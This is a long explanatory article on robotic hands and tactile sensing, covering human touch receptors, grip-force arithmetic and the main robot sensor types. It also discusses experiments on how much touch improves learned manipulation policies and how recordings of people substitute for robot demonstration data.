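A hand can have the right joints and still be weak. Researchers often test hands on a standard list of 33 human grasps, and cheap hands now regularly manage all of them. Pei gives the example of BiDexHand, which completes the list but has an average peak fingertip force of 2.14 newtons. Two such fingers couldn't hold even the dry mug. BiDexHand's thumb also can't reach two of the eleven positions in a standard test of thumb movement, because its base joint has too little range. Pei calls the thumb the hardest joint to build.

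Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist* says the human hand has a "very efficient force-to-volume ratio", which the company aims for in its own designs. The humanoid maker 1X says its tendon-driven hand is meant to equal or exceed human ability. In Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the company says its Neo robot can pick coins out of a wallet, zip up a jacket and use a screwdriver. These tasks are good tests of fine movement, but driving a long screw into hardwood would be a harder test, because the fingers have to grip firmly for perhaps half a minute while the motors heat up.

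## What touch tells a hand, and what robot sensors can measure

Someone driving a screw into hardwood feels the handle start to twist and squeezes harder, usually without noticing. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks takes these figures from the work of Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* includes an estimate that receptors are about four times as dense in the fingertips as in the palm.

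In a review of how people feel and stop slips, Zangrandi, D’Alonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, list four types of receptor:

| Receptor | What it mainly responds to | Number per cm² of fingertip | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel | steady pressure, edges and curves | 100 | 0.5 mm |
| Meissner | small, quick changes in the skin, including the first tiny slips | 150 | 3 mm |
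| Pacinian | vibration, including vibration that travels through a held tool | 20 | 10 mm or more |
| Ruffini | stretching of the skin and the direction of a pull | 10 | 7 mm or more |

Merkel and Ruffini receptors respond for as long as a force lasts. Meissner and Pacinian receptors respond mainly to changes, so they are nearly silent during a steady grip. The brain can use this near-silence as a sign that nothing is moving.

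Muscles and tendons also have sensors. Muscle spindles respond to a muscle's length and stretch, and Golgi tendon organs respond to its tension. A person with numb fingertips therefore still has a rough idea of where the fingers are and how hard they are pulling.

Johansson's film of the match shows how much feeling in the fingertips helps. With normal feeling, the woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With only her fingertips numb, she took about four times as long. She kept failing to get a match out of the box and couldn't pick up one that had fallen on the table. She straightened the matches in the box until she could grasp one, then fumbled to turn it the right way round. The film shows only one person, and grip experiments are better evidence. People who lose the feeling in their fingers often drop things even though they squeeze harder than they need to,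 according to *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation shows that afferents from human fingertips signal slip onset*.

### How hard to squeeze

Suppose two fingers hold a 0.5-kilogram object from either side. To stop it from slipping, each finger must press with at least

force = mg ÷ 2μ,

where m is the mass, g is 9.8 newtons per kilogram and μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the minimum is 4.9 newtons. If the surface gets wet and friction halves, the minimum doubles to 9.8 newtons.

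Zangrandi and colleagues report that people usually grip with 10–40% more force than the minimum. For the dry object that means about 5.4 to 6.9 newtons per finger, which is enough if the coefficient of friction falls to between 0.45 and 0.36, but not if it halves. It is also not enough if the object is jerked upwards at 5 metres per second squared, which raises the minimum to 7.4 newtons. People tighten their grip in advance when they can predict that the minimum will rise, for example when someone pours water into a cup they are holding.

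A robot can measure how hard its fingers press and how hard the object pulls on them, but in a steady grip these two forces don't reveal the coefficient of friction. If each finger presses with 6 newtons and carries half the object's weight, or 2.45 newtons, the coefficient must be at least 0.41. The sensors would give the same readings whether it was 0.42, with the object about to slip, or 0.9, with a secure grip.

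As the load on a human fingertip grows, the outer edge of the contact area starts to slide while the centre still sticks. Meissner and Merkel receptors respond to these small local slips, and the grip tightens before the whole fingertip slides. If the whole contact area does slide, Pacinian receptors detect the vibration, but by then the object is already speeding up, because friction is lower between moving surfaces than between stationary ones.

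The fastest reflex runs through the spinal cord and begins 25–50 milliseconds after a sudden pull. A second reflex, partly controlled by the brain, follows at 50–70 milliseconds, and a deliberate response takes more than 100. Zangrandi and colleagues recommend that an artificial hand correct its grip within 70 milliseconds. An object in free fall drops 2.4 centimetres in that time. If friction still supports 80% of its weight, it slides about half a centimetre.

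### Five kinds of sensor

Most tactile sensors measure how far a soft layer between the object and the electronics deforms. Soft materials recover slowly, so the same force gives a different reading depending on whether the pressure is rising or falling, an effect called hysteresis. A 10% error at 5 newtons is half a newton, as much as the smallest safety margin people use when gripping. Hysteresis needn't rule out good control, though, since human receptors have it too.

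Piezoresistive sensors are the usual choice for mass-produced hands because they are cheap, thin and simple. Pressure squeezes a conductive material and lowers its electrical resistance. They measure only the force pressing straight into the skin, and their readings drift with use, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes. *OpenTac* (2026), which introduces one such skin, reports a test in which a robot pressed on it for ten hours. The readings for the same forces crept upwards after the first two hours and then levelled off, but a harder press always gave a higher reading than a lighter one. A robot could therefore use this skin to detect whether its grip is getting tighter, but would have trouble using it to press with exactly 5 newtons.

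A capacitive sensor has two conducting plates with a soft layer between them. Its capacitance, or ability to store charge, is roughly proportional to the area where the plates overlap divided by the gap. Pressing narrows the gap, and pushing sideways changes the overlap, so some recent designs measure force in several directions. The sensors are thin and sensitive, as *PanoTac* (2026) notes, but electrical noise and temperature also affect their readings.

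A magnetic sensor has a soft skin containing magnets or magnetic particles, and chips underneath measure how the magnetic field changes as the skin deforms. The sensor can therefore measure sideways force as well as pressure. A worn skin can be replaced without replacing the electronics. But the number of chips limits how much detail the sensor can capture, and a steel tool or a nearby motor can disturb the field.

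Barometric sensors are air-pressure chips inside a block of rubber, and each chip is one taxel. The chips are sturdy, inexpensive, and calibrated at the factory. The sensors measure only coarse detail and, in the usual design, can't measure sideways force.

Camera-based sensors have a tiny camera inside the fingertip that films the back of a soft, lit gel. An object pressing into the gel leaves a visible dent, and dots on the gel shift when the object pulls sideways. The image can show details only tens of micrometres apart, finer detail than human skin can resolve, and it can show the edge of the contact starting to slip. But a camera that takes 60 pictures a second can't follow vibration faster than 30 cycles a second, while the skin's Pacinian receptors respond up to about 1,000. These sensors are also bulky, and the gel wears out.

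| Type | Detail | Readings per second | Sideways force | Main faults | Use on hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piezoresistive | millimetres | tens | no | hysteresis, drift | most mass-produced humanoid hands |
| Capacitive | millimetres | depends on the array | in some designs | electrical noise, temperature, hysteresis | iCub research humanoid |
| Magnetic | depends on the number of chips | hundreds | yes | stray fields, hysteresis, ageing skin | PaXini DexH13, with 1,140 sensing cells |
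| Barometric | millimetres | over 100 | no | coarse | Sanctuary AI's hydraulic hand |
| Camera and gel | under a millimetre | 30–60 | yes | bulk, processing time, wear | fingertips of AGILINK's OmniHand 3 |

Figures from different makers are hard to compare, so a direct test is more useful. Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TacO*, put six sensors through the same procedure, which included pressing on most of them for 30 seconds at a time over an hour. Five of the six were:

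| Sensor | Sensing points | Pressing force | Sideways force | Time to reach 90% of full reading | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple force-sensing resistor | 1 | 0.2–20 N | no | 0.02 s | $5 |
| FlexiTac (piezoresistive) | 384 | 0.2–10 N | no | 0.17 s | $35 |
| eFlesh (magnetic) | 5 | 0–30 N | up to 17.5 N | 0.03 s | $35 |
| Daimon (camera) | 76,800 pixels | 0.3–30 N | 0.1–8 N | 0.13 s | $965 |
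| Contact microphone | 1 | vibration only | no | 0.04 s | $27 |

The sixth sensor, which has channels of liquid metal in rubber, took more than a second. The sensors that give the most detail were among the slower ones. Only three of the six reached 90% within the 70 milliseconds recommended for stopping a slip. This comparison somewhat understates the slower sensors' usefulness, because a controller could react as soon as a reading starts to rise.

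A fast sensor also needs a fast controller. The policies that Zorin and colleagues trained ran 32 steps of each action chunk, at 20 steps a second, before computing the next chunk. A new touch reading could therefore take up to 1.6 seconds to affect the robot's movements, by which time a slipping can would have hit the floor. This delay is why some newer hands have a separate contact layer below the policy.

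Even the five-dollar resistor is sensitive enough for holding a half-kilogram object, but it can't measure the sideways pull or detect when the edge of the contact starts to slide. Companies still like to advertise sensitivity. Sanctuary AI reports that its sensors can detect 5 millinewtons, about the weight of half a gram, and Figure says the fingertips of its Figure 03 robot can feel 3 grams. According to Pei, a research fingertip called Digit 360 has about 8.3 million taxels and a force resolution of about 1 millinewton, and it senses heat, smell and vibration up to 10,000 cycles a second.

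### Feeling without a skin

A robot can learn something about contact from parts it already has. If a finger stops moving and its motor's current rises, the finger has probably hit something. But friction in the motor, gears or tendons hides light touches, as in the finger with the 200:1 gear ratio.

Better models of the hand can recover some of the force information that friction obscures. Pei describes a tendon-driven hand, the DexHand 021, that estimates force with an error of less than 0.2 newtons without relying on a skin, which is accurate enough for the safety margins in the grip example. Another group trained a neural network to predict the forces in a finger's tendons to within 3% of the motor's maximum. Neither method shows the shape of the contact or which part of a fingertip has begun to slip.

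Sensors that measure torque directly at the joints avoid errors from friction in the gears, but they take up space and add cost. A force sensor at the base of a fingertip can also locate a touch. If it measures a sideways force of 2 newtons and a torque of 0.04 newton-metres, the force acts 2 centimetres from the sensor (0.04 ÷ 2 = 0.02 metres), and the known shape of the fingertip gives the point of contact. But two touches of 1 newton each, at 1 and 3 centimetres, would produce the same readings.

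Many robot arms have a force sensor at the wrist. It can weigh what the hand is holding and detect when a plug hits the edge of a socket. It can't measure how hard the fingers are gripping, because two fingers squeezing an object push in opposite directions and the forces cancel out at the wrist. The sensor also measures the weight of the hand itself, which is about 7 newtons for a 700-gram hand. The robot must subtract that weight, and the forces from moving the hand, before it can detect a light touch.

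### Always a few years away

Lepora (2025), in *Tactile Robotics*, traces the idea of putting a camera behind a soft skin to an MIT laboratory that wanted to give people a sense of touch when they operated machines remotely. In 1966 a student there, Thomas Strickler, used optical fibres and a television camera to show an operator the inside of a flexible skin as it pressed against things. The work attracted little attention, and the laboratory abandoned it.

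Meanwhile, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was trying to build a robot at MIT that could stack children's blocks by sight and touch. The project failed because of practical problems, and by the early 1970s Minsky's group was simulating the blocks on a computer instead. In 1980 Minsky complained that "we have nothing that can translate feel into feel". Brooks made much the same complaint about recording touch 45 years later.

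In the early 1980s, Leon Harmon, a pioneer of computer vision, sent questionnaires to researchers and companies, and 90% of those who replied felt strongly that robots needed touch. Harmon expected the biggest returns in factories. One chief engineer disagreed, saying that factories needed better control using simple sensors they already had, such as strain gauges and limit switches. Lepora concludes that the engineer was right about the 1980s. Tactile sensors then cost $2,000–4,000 each, or $6,000–12,000 in 2025 money, and a 1989 review found that they had made no significant contribution in factories.

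Lepora calls the years from 1995 to 2009 the "tactile winter". Far fewer reviews of tactile sensing appeared, even as submissions to the main robotics conference rose from under 900 to over 2,100. Lepora tentatively suggests that researchers had become realistic about the difficulties, and that years of work had produced many competing sensors, all with problems. A 2008 review said that touch "always seems to be a few years away from widespread utility". The number of reviews is only a rough measure of a field, and companies kept releasing new tactile sensors throughout the period, so the decline was mainly in academic interest.

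Reviewers at the time gave several reasons for the slow progress. Robot skin has to cover a large, curved surface that bends, whereas a camera is a single part. Touch also includes pressure, texture, friction and temperature, and nobody knew which of these a robot most needed. Vision researchers could buy a camera and start analyzing images, while touch researchers were still trying to build a usable sensor.

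Interest in robot touch recovered after 2010, and camera-based sensors became one of the field's main themes because they could use technology developed for much larger industries. Webcams and then smartphones made tiny cameras cheap, 3D printing made it easy to try out new skins, and image-recognition software could also interpret dents in a gel. Robot hands in university labs have since learned to turn objects in their fingers using such sensors. Lepora thinks tactile robotics could now reach widespread commercial use. That prediction warrants some caution, because experts have said similar things since the 1980s and Lepora's own laboratory developed one of the camera-based sensors. But this time, hands with touch sensors all over the palm are already on sale, and Pei reports that touch became a selling point in 2026.

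### What still gets in the way

A robot's fingertip has to be soft to feel things, but it also rubs and bangs against everything the robot handles. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, MIT, 2026) tested two widely used camera-based sensors, GelSight Mini and DIGIT. Their surface films tore after 24–30 seconds of sanding. When a probe pressed on them with 39 newtons, 45 times a minute, they tore after 25–35 minutes, or roughly 1,100 to 1,600 presses.

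Cottrell and colleagues' own fingertip has a tough polyurethane film over the gel. It survived two to three hours of sanding, and all nine samples still worked after at least five days (about 324,000 presses) under the probe. The probe comparison slightly favors the new design, because the commercial sensors were timed only to their first tear, and a torn sensor may still work for a while. The probe also pressed four times as hard as the wet grip in the example, so the test can't predict how long either kind would last at work. These sensors have no accepted durability standard, so it is hard for buyers to compare them.

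Wiring is also a problem. A grid of 12 by 32 sensing points needs 384 separate signal wires, or 44 if the points share row and column lines. Sharing saves space, but a single break can disable a whole row, and signals can leak between neighbouring points. The wires also have to cross finger joints that bend repeatedly. Fingertip cameras need fewer wires but send much more data. Five of them with 320 × 240 colour pixels, at 60 frames a second, produce about 69 megabytes a second before compression.

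Some robot hands may have more sensors than they need. In one study that Pei describes, researchers cut the number of sensors on a hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. But the best 21 to keep would presumably differ from job to job, which makes it harder to cut sensors from a general-purpose robot.

Calibration, which means finding out which reading corresponds to which force, is another problem. Two skins from the same mould can give different readings, and the readings change as the material ages. The review *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) warns that wear can spoil a camera-based sensor's calibration without any visible failure, so the robot keeps using wrong force estimates. Replaceable skins help with wear, but each new skin may need calibrating. The magnetic skin AnySkin seems to avoid this, since policies trained with one copy also worked with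 others without calibration.

Touch data has no common format. For the same grasp, the simple resistor in Zorin and colleagues' test gives one number, eFlesh gives five forces with directions, and the Daimon sensor gives a picture. A policy trained on one of these outputs can't directly use the others. Even camera-based touch sensors differ. The survey *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) found that 7 of 15 learning systems with such sensors used the GelSight family, and the other 8 used various designs. A lab that changes its sensors may have to collect its touch data again.

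A large model might learn to translate between sensors. Pei describes FTP-1, a policy trained on about 3,000 hours of data from 21 sensors. It beat the comparison models by 17% on sensor setups it had trained on and by 31% on two it hadn't. Two new setups is a small test, but the result suggests that touch data from one sensor can be of some use to a robot with a different sensor.

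## How much touch improves learned skills

A robot with good touch sensors still has to learn how to use the readings. Researchers measure how much touch helps by training one policy with it and another without it, then comparing their success rates on the same robot. Touch raises the success rate in most of these comparisons, but the reported gain ranges from a few percentage points to almost seventy.

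*MILE* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a moderate benefit from touch. The researchers recorded demonstrations with an exoskeleton whose joints match those of the robot hand, and adding camera-based touch sensing at the fingertips raised success by 25% on average. *DexViTac* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. In 30 attempts per task, a five-fingered Inspire hand had to squeeze a pipette bulb, erase a whiteboard, insert a marker and collect fruit of varying softness. A policy that used only camera images succeeded in 17.5% of attempts on average, and the full system with touch succeeded in 85.8%.

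Touch accounts for only part of that difference, because Chen and colleagues also pretrained the part of the network that processes touch. Without this pretraining, the policy with touch averaged 48.3%, so adding touch accounts for about 31 of the 68 points and the pretraining for the other 37. Touch may have contributed fewer than 31 points, because the camera-only policy may also have lacked the hand's joint readings. The team also chose the tasks because it expected cameras to be insufficient for them.

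A policy that receives no touch readings can still benefit from touch data during training. *KineDex* (2025) used a robot arm and a hand with 120 sensing points on each finger, and compared its policy with a version that had no touch input. That version still learned to output target fingertip forces from what the sensors had recorded, so the comparison tests the value of live touch readings rather than of touch data in general.

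### Two balls and no camera

The clearest evidence for touch comes from a robot that couldn't see at all. Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *No Eyes, No Problem*, taught a four-fingered Shadow hand to roll two Baoding balls around each other in its palm, as people do for exercise. The balls were 4 centimetres across and weighed 55 grams each. The policy learned entirely in simulation and received only joint readings and 16 touch signals, each of which was simply on or off. On the real hand, the averages over ten trials were:

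| Policy | Full rotations before a drop | Time before a drop |
|---|---|---|
| With touch | 34.75 | 95 s |
| Same policy, touch signals set to zero | 5.0 | 19 s |
| Separate policy trained without touch | 4.4 | 21 s |
| Recorded movements, replayed without feedback | 1.7 | 6 s |

Neither comparison is perfect. Setting the touch signals to zero puts a policy trained with them at a disadvantage, and the policy trained without touch had a simpler training procedure. But both gave about five rotations, which makes the benefit of touch hard to dismiss. Results with touch ranged from 2 rotations to 74.

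The hand repeated its rolling movement at about the same pace with or without touch. With touch, 90% of the cycles swapped the balls, compared with 58% when the touch signals were zero. The policy had learned a rhythm that mostly worked, and touch helped the policy correct it when a ball ended up in the wrong place.

Adding touch initially made performance on the real hand worse. With the same basic training as the policy without touch, a policy with touch averaged only 0.35 rotations, although it had been the fastest of all in simulation. Its commands were too quick for the real motors, and the team found that policies trained on clean touch signals relied too heavily on individual sensors. Training with varying speed limits raised the average only to 0.5. To keep the policy from depending on any one sensor, the team then froze up to six of the twelve simple force sensors on or off throughout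 each training episode, and this produced the 34.75 rotations.

Some in-hand rotation doesn't need touch sensors. Pei describes HORA, a policy that turned dozens of real objects about one axis using only joint readings. A single object pressing on the fingers changes those readings, but two light balls that sometimes lose contact with the fingers change them much less.

### Which tasks benefit

*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons that start from the same large pretrained model, trained for two delicate tasks with and without an added touch module. The results are below, along with those for Chen and colleagues' policy without touch pretraining, which is the fairer comparison with cameras alone.

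| Task | Hand | Attempts per version | Without touch | With touch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a marker | Inspire | 30 | 13% | 40% | Chen and colleagues |
| Squeeze a pipette bulb | Inspire | 30 | 7% | 43% | Chen and colleagues |
| Erase a whiteboard | Inspire | 30 | 17% | 57% | Chen and colleagues |
| Collect soft and hard fruit | Inspire | 30 | 33% | 53% | Chen and colleagues |
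| Pull out a paper cup | Sharpa Wave | 20 | 65% | 75% | Bi and colleagues |
| Tear paper | Wuji Hand 2 | 20 | 55% | 70% | Bi and colleagues |

With the large model, the robots succeeded two more times with the cup and three more times with the paper when they had touch. Over both tasks, they succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts without touch and 29 of 40 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

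Some of the better evidence that touch helps comes from tight insertion. Pei reports that T3, a touch model pretrained on more than 3 million samples from 13 sensors, did 53% better than policies without touch at inserting a multi-pin plug with sub-millimetre precision. At that scale, it is hard to tell from a camera image whether the pins have caught on an edge, but the sideways force changes immediately.

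Touch also helps when something blocks the view. TacVLA, a VLA with touch, did 60% better than its comparison models at picking objects out of a box. In another study, combining touch with vision improved tracking of an object in a robot hand by up to 94% when the fingers hid most of it. Losing sight of the object is a common reason for failure, though better tracking doesn't guarantee better handling.

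Results for plain grasping are mixed. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (2024) introduced a hand with 17 camera-based touch sensors covering most of its surface, and Pei reports that it did significantly better than alternatives without touch in 600 real trials. But another tactile VLA, OmniVTLA, improved on its baseline by only 6.2% at picking and placing objects. It succeeded every time, so the task left little room for touch to help. *UniTacHand* (2025) also found a small gain, from 43.3% to 50.0%, for a policy trained only on robot data.

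Wiping needs touch even though it looks easy, because the robot has to keep pressing while it moves. None of these studies tested folding. Researchers have less reason to test touch for folding, because robots already fold towels and shirts with cameras alone and a towel tolerates a wide range of grip forces.

### When touch adds nothing, or does harm

In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026), a robot with a two-fingered gripper unplugged a fibre-optic connector, cleaned it and plugged it back in. Readings from a wrist force sensor helped only with plugging it in. They made no measurable difference to grasping or cleaning, so the team left them out of the policies for those steps.

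A second camera helped much more. With only a wrist camera, the combined score for grasping and insertion was 36% over 48 trials. With a second camera aimed at the scene, it was 76%. The wrist sensor doesn't measure touch at the fingertips, so these results don't directly compare touch with vision. They do show that a robot with a poor camera setup can seem to need touch when it needs a better view.

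The study that cut a Shadow hand's sensors from 92 to 21 also gives a less favourable picture of touch than its headline number suggests. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Optimization of Tactile Sensor Configurations for Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, worked entirely in simulation, with sensors that registered only contact or no contact. The hand with 21 sensors kept 93.1% of the full array's performance at turning a block, but a hand with no touch sensors kept 67.3%. The 21 sensors therefore preserved about 79% of the benefit of touch:

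(93.1 − 67.3) ÷ (100 − 67.3) ≈ 0.79.

Adding sensors didn't always help either. Hands with 39 and 62 sensors kept only about 86% of the full performance, less than the hand with 21. Guo and colleagues estimated that the sensors on the middle finger made learning worse, probably because they mostly registered accidental contact that the policy had to learn to ignore. A policy given only the sensors they had ranked as useless or harmful did worse at turning a capsule than a policy with no touch (47% of full performance, compared with 58%).

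The ranking of individual fingers is tentative, because the team estimated the effects of 21 sensors from only 22 layouts. The supposedly harmful sensors made no difference on the block. The broader finding that extra touch signals can mislead a policy is more convincing, because Deshmukh and colleagues found the same thing on a real hand.

### Why large models are slow to learn touch

Large pretrained models are trained on a great deal of video and almost no touch data. Most public datasets that combine human touch with video contain fewer than 30 hours. *TouchThinker* (2026) pooled nine touch datasets from seven kinds of sensor and got about a million frames, or about nine hours at 30 frames a second. Bi and colleagues assembled about 130,000 hours of first-person video for pretraining.

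Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded *TouchScale*, the largest of the new touch datasets, with one set of equipment. Its 500 hours of recordings come from about 20 people who wore cameras and gloves with 880 sensing points per hand while they poured, wrung out cloths, tightened screws and did other everyday jobs.

Li and colleagues used the dataset to train an existing tactile VLA to predict how touch would change over the next few moments. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 robot demonstrations per task. Over four tasks with 20 attempts each, average success rose from 22.5% without the extra training to 57.5% with it. Training on a fifth of the dataset gave 30%, and training on three fifths gave 50%.

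Both versions had touch sensors, so the experiment tests the effect of training on more touch data, not of having the sensors. It also doesn't separate the effect of the touch data from that of the accompanying video, because the comparison model received neither. The video may explain part of the improvement. The model's predictions of future touch were still only 3.3% accurate on robot data, and its errors in those predictions barely correlated with its errors in choosing movements (0.12). Settling this would require training a third version on the same 500 hours with the touch data removed.

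The weaker version had touch input, yet it sorted a soft object from a hard one in only 2 of 20 attempts. It may have failed at grasping or placing the objects, but it may also have made little use of touch.

A network can easily learn to ignore a new input such as touch. In ordinary imitation learning, training reduces the average difference between the policy's movements and the demonstrator's. Suppose touch matters in only 5% of a demonstration, because the hand is reaching or carrying the rest of the time. A model that ignores touch can still match the demonstrator well in the other 95% and have a small average error. But that 5% may include the moment when the plug jams or the cup begins to slip.

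The speed of touch sensors also causes problems. Chen and colleagues' sensors can take 1,000 readings a second, but the team kept only 60 a second to match the video. Pei reports that feeding touch data at a high rate into a slow pretrained model disrupts the model, while lowering the rate loses the brief vibrations that reveal a slip.

### Adding touch without retraining everything

Many developers now leave the large model slow and add a small, fast network to handle contact. Bi and colleagues adapted this arrangement from T-Rex, an earlier system. The large model gradually refines random numbers into an action chunk but stops before finishing it. The robot divides the unfinished chunk into short pieces. Just before the robot carries out each piece, the small network uses the latest touch readings to finish it. If the cup has moved, the next piece can change without running the large model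 again.

Reactive Diffusion Policy also pairs a slow policy with a fast network for touch. TacVLA instead passes touch data to the main model only during contact, so the model doesn't process meaningless readings while the hand moves through the air. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict future touch, which encourages it to use the readings even when the demonstrator's movements are easy to predict from the images.

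Pei's survey contains many favourable results for models that use touch, but most come from grippers or insertion tasks, and there is little evidence from hands with 20 or more DoF. ForceVLA improved on its baselines by 23.2% on contact-heavy tasks using a six-axis force signal. This supports force sensing but provides little evidence about how much a skin with hundreds of taxels would help. Papers that report a gain are also more likely to be published than papers that report none.

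Touch data would be cheaper to collect from people than from robots, but it has to be compatible with the robot's sensors. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by putting identical sensors on the glove and the robot hand. *TouchBridge* (2026) also uses matching fingertip sensors. When it converts a human demonstration into robot movements, it is designed to preserve which patches of the fingertips touch the object, not just the finger positions. Collecting demonstrations this way was seven times faster, and the resulting policies did nearly as well as those trained on robot data.

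Other methods allow the sensors to differ. TactAlign learns to convert readings from a glove and a robot hand into a shared code, with similar numbers for similar contacts. It doesn't need recordings of both doing the same thing at the same time. *TacOT* (2026) compares movement and touch to find corresponding moments in human and robot demonstrations, such as when each hand closes on a bottle, even if one demonstration is slower. It then trains the policy to represent those moments similarly.

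Alignment can't restore information that a sensor never recorded. The TouchScale gloves measure pressure but not sideways force, so they can't directly measure how hard an object pulls on the skin. Bi and colleagues point out that gloves also wrinkle and stretch as the hand bends, which produces false contacts. Robot hands often have thicker fingers or longer little fingers than human hands, so a glove made for a person doesn't fit them.

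### When a camera can replace touch

Physical Intelligence's robots could spread peanut butter without force sensors, probably because, as Holson suggested, a camera can show how far things bend. The smallest force a camera can detect is roughly

force = stiffness × smallest visible movement.

If a wrist camera can detect a movement of half a millimetre, the smallest change in force it can detect depends on the combined stiffness of the gripper and the object. If bread and the gripper's rubber together have a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the limit is about 0.25 newtons, which is sensitive enough for making a sandwich. At 5,000 newtons per metre the limit is 2.5 newtons, and with a steel tool in a hard gripper, at perhaps 100,000 newtons per metre, it is 50 newtons. A camera-based touch sensor works on the same principle at much closer range.

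Softer fingers therefore make cameras more useful. Slow tasks do too, because the robot can look, press a little and look again. A camera helps much less when the hand hides the contact, when neither surface bends visibly, or when an object is slippery but doesn't look it. A robot can hold slippery objects by always gripping hard, unless they are also fragile.

Li and colleagues' data gives a rough measure of how much video can reveal about touch. They trained a model to predict from video which parts of a person's hand were in contact, then tested it on recordings made with a different glove. The overlap between predicted and measured contact was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.31 when the model was trained on a tenth of the data. This partly supports Brooks. Ordinary video contains some information about touch, but even a model trained on hundreds of hours of measured touch recovered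 it poorly. The different glove may account for some of the errors.

Camera images also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. The policy trained by He and colleagues failed when someone removed a red block from the background, and again when a cable on the robot's arm hung differently. Neither change would have affected the pressure on the connector. Touch might therefore make a policy more reliable in unfamiliar rooms even if it adds little in the laboratory, but none of these experiments tested that.

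### A fairer test

A decisive experiment would compare five versions of a system, all with the same robot hand, pretrained model and demonstrations. The first would use the best available camera setup, including close views of the fingers. The second would add touch. The third would have the same touch network but receive readings from a different attempt, to check that any gain came from the readings and not from the larger network. The last two would have a fast contact controller, one using touch and the other using only motor currents and joint angles, so that the benefit of faster reactions isn't mistaken for the benefit of better sensing.

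The tasks should vary one difficulty at a time. For example, the robot could insert the same plug in plain view and behind a screen, or lift the same thin cup when it is dry and when it is wet but still looks dry. A policy that uses only cameras should do nearly as well as one that uses touch on the easy version of each task, and fall behind on the hard version. If it is equally far behind on both, it was probably just a poor policy.

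Twenty attempts are far too few for this. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 17.5% and 48.3% in Chen and colleagues' study would take about 33 attempts each. Confirming Bi and colleagues' rise from 60% to 72.5% would take about 220.

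The team should also repeat the comparison with 50, 500 and 5,000 demonstrations. If the camera policy catches up as demonstrations are added, touch mainly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, which would support Hausman's and Levine's side of the argument. If it still does worse on the hidden plug and the wet cup no matter how many demonstrations it gets, those tasks need information that the cameras don't supply.

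## How far recordings of people can replace robot data

Collecting 5,000 demonstrations of a single task on a robot would produce about 227 hours of data if they were as long on average as Physical Intelligence's sock demonstrations, and a general-purpose robot has to learn thousands of tasks. Many developers now record people doing the tasks with their own hands, which is faster and doesn't take up a robot.

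Each hour of teleoperation data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's time to drive it. AgiBot World, a large public dataset, contains more than a million recordings from 100 robots, but they total only 2,976 hours, or about 30 hours per robot, according to Pei. Figure trained the first version of its Helix model on about 500 hours of teleoperation, according to The Robot Report. The humanoid maker 1X (2026) thinks teaching a model tasks that people find simple takes tens of thousands of hours of robot data. According to industry estimates for China, teleoperation costs 500–1,000 yuan per hour (roughly $70–140), while first-person video costs 100–200 yuan.

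Recordings of people are already far more plentiful than robot data. The published figures below come from Pei and *DreamDojo*. The company figures come from 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (for Generalist), gmagazine (for Dyna Robotics), 杨's 2026 article *LiberAI发布世界动作模型Liber‑0* (for LiberAI), and Figure's own *Introducing Index*.

| Collection | Hours | What it contains | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
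| AgiBot World | 2,976 | teleoperated robots | published |
| YUBI | 8,434 | people using hand-held grippers | published |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | first-person video with hand movements | published |
| DreamDojo | about 44,000 | first-person video | published |
| Generalist's GEN-1 | over 500,000 | mainly people wearing pincers | company |
| Dyna-2 | over 1 million | first-person video | company |
| Liber-0 | over 2.2 million | mostly web video, some glove and robot data | company |
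| Figure's Index | about 43,000 a day | video that people upload through an app | company |

Index's upload rate of 30 minutes of video per second is measured before Figure discards anything. At that rate, the app takes about an hour and forty minutes to collect as many hours as AgiBot World contains, but it would need about 56 years to reach the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate.

### From the robot's own hand to web video

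The closest substitute for robot data comes from a person using the robot's own hand. With a hand-held gripper, the person opens and closes two fingers like the robot's, while a camera on the gripper records roughly what the robot's wrist camera would. The RealDexUMI project goes further by mounting a jointed robot hand on the person's hand. Pei reports that the resulting policies succeeded in 88.75% of attempts across eight tasks, or 70% without touch data, and that one policy worked on three different arms. However, the recordings suit only one design of hand.

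Gloves and exoskeletons let collectors use their own fingers. DexUMI's exoskeleton limits the wearer's fingers to movements the robot hand can make, and software then removes the human hand from the images. With DEXOP, the wearer moves an unpowered robot hand with their fingers and feels its resistance. Collecting data this way was 2.4–8 times faster than teleoperation. The company Sunday uses $200 gloves that match the shape and sensors of its robot's hand, and says more than 2,000 people have recorded about ten million episodes with them.

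A glove can also record touch. In *OSMO*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) fitted a person and a robot hand with the same glove, which has 12 sensors that measure both pressure and sideways force. Their policy learned a contact-heavy task from human recordings alone.

First-person video requires only a camera worn on the head. Some headsets track the fingers directly, but otherwise software must estimate the hand's movements from the images. Figure paid $15 million for more than 16 million videos, a little under a dollar each. Every 1,000 hours of video include 373 tasks in 116 places, so the robot can learn from far more kitchens and workshops than a laboratory could build. Figure filters the videos, checks them for fraud, removes near-duplicates and evens out the mix of tasks.

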